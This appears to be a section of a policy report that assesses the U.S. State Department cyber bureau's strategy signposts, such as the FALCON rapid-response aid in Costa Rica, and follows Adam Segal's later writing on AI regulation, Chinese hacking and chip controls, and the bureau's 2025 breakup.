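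The Strategy ends with four early signposts of progress: agreement on responsible AI, shared principles for digital infrastructure, more practical UN talks on cyber security, and faster aid. GAO told Congress in April 2025 that it had not assessed progress toward the Strategy's goals and that it was too early to tell whether the bureau's efforts were producing measurable results. The evidence for each signpost is therefore partial, and much of it comes from the officials responsible.

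The bureau made its clearest progress in speeding up aid. In July 2024 it advertised for organizations to run a response service called FALCON. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Assistance Leveraged for Cybersecurity Operational Needs (FALCON)* (2024) told applicants that they might have to answer a call within six hours and leave for the affected country within 48 hours of approval.

The service was first used that November, when ransomware hit RECOPE, Costa Rica's state oil company. In The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program*, Fick said help arrived in about 36 hours. The team stayed for roughly ten days, removing the attackers, restoring data from backups and strengthening the company's systems. The operation cost around $500,000 of FALCON's $10 million. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said the Americans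 had helped tremendously, but it also mattered that her country had already backed up crucial data on separate servers.

This was a great improvement on the months of delay in Albania, but it was only one case. The department had expected to pay for rapid response from the new fund, and Segal later said the fund was supporting countries that had come under attack, but FALCON's initial money came from the CHIPS Act. The department had also hoped its aid would lead partner governments to invest more of their own money, but eight months was too short to judge whether it had.

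Progress on infrastructure was more uneven, well advanced for cables but not for cloud services and data centers. In December 2024 the bureau's Pacific project landed an undersea cable in Tuvalu. The United States and other governments were paying for branches from a commercial cable network while Google was building it, which is much cheaper than adding them later. In September the United States, the European Union, Japan and others had also endorsed a joint statement on undersea cable security. Data centers that would let Pacific governments move their records to the cloud, as Ukraine had done, belonged to a later phase of the project.

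The department wanted a permanent forum at the UN, and in July 2024 a UN working group open to all members agreed on the outline of one. The "action-oriented" body was meant for more practical discussions, but it was not yet operating in January 2025. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), the subcommittee chairman Keith Self said the State Department had agreed to a separately negotiated UN cybercrime treaty against the bureau's recommendations. He asked how much authority the bureau really had.

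On AI, the department had hoped for consensus on guiding principles and major investment in ways to test advanced systems. The principles had spread beyond the G7. In May 2024, Japan launched a group of countries that supported the Hiroshima process, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Work on testing had progressed less. The American and British AI safety institutes had begun to work together, but the OECD was not yet collecting companies' reports on how they applied the Hiroshima code of conduct. Both goals also depended on American policy staying the same, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

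## Segal's writing since June 2024 and what became of the bureau

After he left the State Department, Segal wrote mainly about AI and Chinese hacking. Most of this work makes little direct use of his time in government. The main exception is his January 2025 Hoover Institution interview, in which he discussed the Strategy and predicted which parts the Trump administration would keep.

### A regulator for AI

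In November 2024, three weeks after Trump's election, Sebastian Elbaum, CFR's technologist-in-residence, and Segal published *Artificial Intelligence Priorities for the Next Administration*. They argued that the market often rewards companies for releasing an AI product first, before they can be sure it is safe, and that no federal agency had the expertise, money and legal authority to check.

They proposed an AI Commission modeled on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety. It would inspect AI systems, judge whether they were fit for their intended uses, investigate incidents, penalize companies and order recalls. They proposed this knowing that Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order on AI and wanted a smaller government.

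The comparison with cars works well for investigations, because a regulator that finds the cause of one accident can warn every manufacturer. It works less well for recalls, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not an open model that people have already downloaded. Segal made a related point in the Hoover interview, saying that open models spread very quickly and that it was uncertain what controls the United States could keep on them.

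Elbaum and Segal also wanted more public money for AI research in universities. The National Science Foundation spent over $800 million on such research in 2023, roughly the cost of training a couple of large models, while OpenAI's computing costs could reach $7 billion in 2024. They feared that universities would train too few researchers and, more fundamentally, lose the ability to judge the technology independently of the companies selling it. On energy, they recommended faster permits, incentives to modernize the grid and support for advanced nuclear power. They warned that more efficient chips and models might not reduce energy consumption, because people might use AI more.

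Congress had not created such a regulator by early December 2026, although members had proposed bills to do so. The White House was relying on what *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) called a voluntary program of self-policing. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. This resembles the investigative work Elbaum and Segal had in mind, but the inquiry concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, and the agency has no general mandate to inspect or recall AI systems.

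### Chinese hacking and DeepSeek

The day after Trump's inauguration, *Foreign Affairs* published Segal's article "China Has Raised the Cyber Stakes". It is about the Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, who had broken into American telecommunications companies. According to the subtitle, the hack revealed America's "profound vulnerability".

In the Hoover Institution interview a week later, Segal distinguished this kind of spying from the work of another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, which had entered critical infrastructure, including ports, apparently to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. In such a conflict, the hackers could cause disruption in the United States and slow American decisions. Beijing could also use the threat of disruption as a deterrent.

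The distinction affects how Washington can respond. Segal thought the United States could hardly condemn China for political and military espionage, since it spies on other governments too, and should defend itself better. It could respond to preparations for sabotage by disrupting the hackers before they attacked, or by trying to agree with China that some targets were off limits. But he had no doubt that the United States also makes such preparations against China.

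Segal saw one precedent for effective pressure in the agreement on hacking for commercial gain that China signed while Obama was president. He thought leaks that Washington might sanction someone very senior had probably led China to negotiate.

This interview and the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal* also covered the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released a model that could compete with American ones and seemed to need far fewer advanced chips. Many people concluded that American restrictions on selling chips to China had failed. Segal called this premature because controls on hardware take time to work and the Biden administration had only just closed some loopholes. DeepSeek's chief executive had said chips were the company's biggest constraint. China would also need large numbers of chips to spread AI through its economy, which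 Segal thought mattered as much as any single breakthrough.

He also doubted that the model had been so cheap. The widely reported $6 million covered only the last stage of training, and analysts put the company's total investment at about $1.3 billion. But he conceded that the controls had pushed Chinese universities and state laboratories to work more closely with companies, which would make China more innovative in the long run.

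The chief executive's complaint is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that they would keep the United States ahead. Later events haven't settled that question, partly because the policy changed. By January 2026 the Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, although a Commerce Department official said in July that "very few" had been shipped.

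Segal and his colleagues also wrote shorter pieces for the Council on Foreign Relations about TikTok and about the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's $100 billion investment in the United States.

### Work in 2026

Segal wrote the part on China in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, which appeared in January. People invoke China in every kind of argument about AI policy, he noted, so a great deal depends on what is actually happening there. He recommended watching four things:

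- Innovation, and how widely AI spreads through the economy. Chinese companies advertise their language models, but chipmakers may have reasons to exaggerate or hide their progress, and the spread of AI is harder still to measure.
- Use by the military and intelligence services. Chinese operators had already used AI agents in cyberattacks in 2025.
- The position of private companies, which drive most of China's AI development while the Communist Party presses them to make the country more self-reliant.
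- Uptake abroad. A country's choice of supplier depends partly on whether a system fits its existing arrangements for payments, identification and privacy.

Segal asked for "some humility" because none of these has clear markers. The piece lists questions to investigate and makes few predictions. Its last item is closest to his government work, since the Strategy had also treated compatible rules as a way to win partners.

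In May 2026 he made a broader argument in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay in the CFR series *The Future of American Strategy*. He wrote that the United States and China dominate AI. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. Countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in one part of the industry, such as chips or energy, or to benefit from using AI well. Segal was unsure whether national control of AI was more than a "pipe dream" for them. If advanced models begin to improve themselves rapidly, these countries may never catch up. This outlook is more pessimistic than the one he had expressed when writing about digital solidarity.

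The essay also discusses the power of AI companies. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The leading companies also understand the technology better than regulators do. Segal warned that they could set standards before governments did, or cut off a weaker country during a dispute over taxes or online content.

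He wanted a "productive and predictable balance of power" between these companies and the state, but thought none existed. His example was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran. Segal wrote that who should govern AI remained an open question, although he and Elbaum had proposed a partial answer in 2024.

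In July the Council on Foreign Relations published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey by Segal and three colleagues. They asked more than 350 experts to predict how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, on a scale from zero to 100. The average score was 32, and over 80 percent of the experts gave a score below 50. They split almost evenly on whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced models. Segal and his colleagues suggested that some of this disagreement might reflect different ideas of what counts as the spread of frontier AI. More than 70 percent of the experts thought that a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent. These are predictions about a fast-moving technology nine years ahead, but they show that the experts had little confidence in the kind of international agreement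 that the Strategy promoted.

Segal's most detailed proposals came in September. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, argued that American efforts to deter Chinese hacking had not changed China's behavior. AI had made the problem more urgent, because it can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders fix them. The same tools can strengthen software, and the United States led China in AI only by months. They wanted Washington to:

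- require major technology providers to share information about threats, and place sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure
- disrupt Chinese hacking campaigns and prepare sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies
- make companies liable for selling insecure products, and set mandatory security standards for critical sectors
- rebuild the government's own staff and expertise.

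In *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, an article introducing the report, Segal acknowledged that some of the report's eighteen recommendations would be expensive for industry and that others could provoke Chinese retaliation. As a diplomatic document, the Strategy relied heavily on norms, joint condemnation and aid, while the new proposals depend much more on American law and on what American companies do.

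The Trump administration was doing the opposite on several of these points. Ferren wrote in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* that it had withdrawn minimum cybersecurity requirements for telecommunications companies, the industry that Salt Typhoon had attacked. It had also paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect trade talks with China.

Segal criticized Trump for telling reporters in May that the United States does plenty of hacking against China too, because he thought such remarks undermined deterrence. Segal had made much the same point about American hacking to Economy in 2025, so his objection is to a president saying it while trying to deter Beijing.

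On 2 December 2026 Segal discussed a run of technology failures on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?*. Asked whether AI was very good or most software was very bad, he said both were true. He identified two probable causes of the failures: AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and companies and governments sometimes break other things when they rush to repair known flaws. He attributed the breach of the FBI to the first cause and Microsoft's outage to the second. This judgment was provisional, because it usually takes days or weeks to work out who carried out an attack and why.

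### The division of the bureau

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the bureau would move from the deputy secretary's office to the part of the department responsible for economic affairs. The larger change came in July, when the department cut about 1,350 positions. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) reported that the bureau lost people who worked on relations with individual countries and on communications strategy. Between nine and eleven of its employees lost their jobs. The department also reassigned Bachus, who had led the bureau again since Fick's departure in January, and divided up the bureau's work:

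- The unit that negotiated norms of responsible state behavior went to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats.
- The Digital Freedom unit effectively closed, and many of its staff moved to public diplomacy.
- Strategy and communications staff joined the under secretary's office.
- The telecommunications unit and the foreign aid program stayed in the bureau.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the department also dismissed the five civil servants who worked for the technology envoy, whose office had led work on AI strategy. Some Foreign Service officers remained there, but their future was unclear.

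Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, argued that separating specialists in cybersecurity, digital policy and aid could make policy less coordinated and attacks harder to respond to. An unnamed critic told Cybersecurity Dive that cybersecurity "is not 'emerging'" and wondered whether the people planning the reorganization understood what cybersecurity was. SC Media's *US cyber defenses to be undermined by State Department reorganization, experts say* quoted Justin Sherman, head of Global Cyber Strategies, who said that dismissing diplomats with technical expertise made the United States more vulnerable. The department replied that it wanted to become more accountable and remove offices it considered duplicative or outdated.

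There had been some duplication, for instance between the Digital Freedom unit and the human rights bureau. But this does not explain why the department separated cybersecurity from digital policy after creating the bureau to bring them together. The response to the attack on Albania had needed both cyber diplomats and aid officials, who have worked in different bureaus since July 2025.

Because the bureau continued to operate and gave more attention to AI, Ferren's description of it as "fractured" in a March 2026 article is more accurate than his statement in the same article that the department had "dismantled" it. In May 2026 Russ Headlee, the senior official then in charge, represented the bureau at the first AI ministerial between the United States and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The meeting covered AI infrastructure, adoption, innovation and governance.

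On 7 August the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, a telecommunications official from the Commerce Department, as the second ambassador-at-large, filling a post that had been vacant for over eighteen months. The vote was 51 to 47, but it covered more than 70 nominees at once (Matishak, *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, 2026), so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. At his hearing in April, Cassady had said he did not yet have a strong view on whether to sell advanced chips to China.

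Matishak was unsure how much influence Cassady would have after the reorganization. By law, the head of the bureau still leads the department's cybersecurity diplomacy, but the unit that did most of this work now belongs to another bureau. In October the department also ordered its staff to write "super intelligence" instead of AI in emails, speeches, websites and titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026).

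### Segal's forecasts

In the Hoover Institution interview, nine days after Trump took office, Segal said the new administration would not keep digital solidarity and "definitely" not the work on AI governance. He expected it to continue promoting trusted infrastructure and urged it to stay in the international effort against ransomware.

He was largely right about digital solidarity. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House asks allies to carry a fair share of the costs, but Ferren found no framework in it for working with them. On 12 June, the administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company suspended access worldwide. Three weeks earlier, Segal had warned that AI companies might cut countries off, though in this case the American company did so because of its own government. The administration lifted the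 ban later that month, but Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States had shown it held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies.

Rubio responded with a cable in which he told American diplomats to oppose "so-called 'digital sovereignty'", including requirements to keep data locally and fees on internet platforms (Reuters, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, The Jerusalem Post). The Strategy had objected to the same policies, but its offer to partners did not survive. Rubio wanted diplomats to tell other countries that building their own competing AI from scratch would waste time and money, whereas Segal had wanted America's allies to have strong systems too. Komaitis (2026) observed in *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon* that Washington supports "AI sovereignty" when it means choosing American technology over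 Chinese, but opposes it when it would weaken American companies.

The forecast about AI governance was right about Biden's policies, since Trump had already revoked Biden's order on AI, but it has been less accurate about AI governance in general. On 2 June 2026 Trump asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of cybersecurity testing before release, and the ASEAN meeting had governance on its agenda. Like the company commitments of 2023, the administration's approach is voluntary, but it emphasizes national security more and international agreement much less.

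The administration supported trusted infrastructure in its statements, but the practical work suffered. Segal believed that Rubio was "totally onboard" with the idea. Rubio's cable promoted American AI infrastructure for its secure supply chains, and Cassady told senators that he wanted to work with "trusted partners". After the July 2025 cuts, however, an opinion article in CyberScoop called on Congress to renew cyber aid and restart secure technology projects. Segal had allowed for a setback, saying that much would depend on the administration's review of foreign aid.

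The administration did not follow his advice on ransomware. He had called the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments that cooperate against such attacks, a success, partly because other countries had taken over much of the work. It kept growing and reached 74 countries and organizations, according to *Cyber Conundrum* (2026). But its annual meeting took place outside Washington for the first time in five years, and David Koh, the head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, said that "almost no one from the U.S. administration came".
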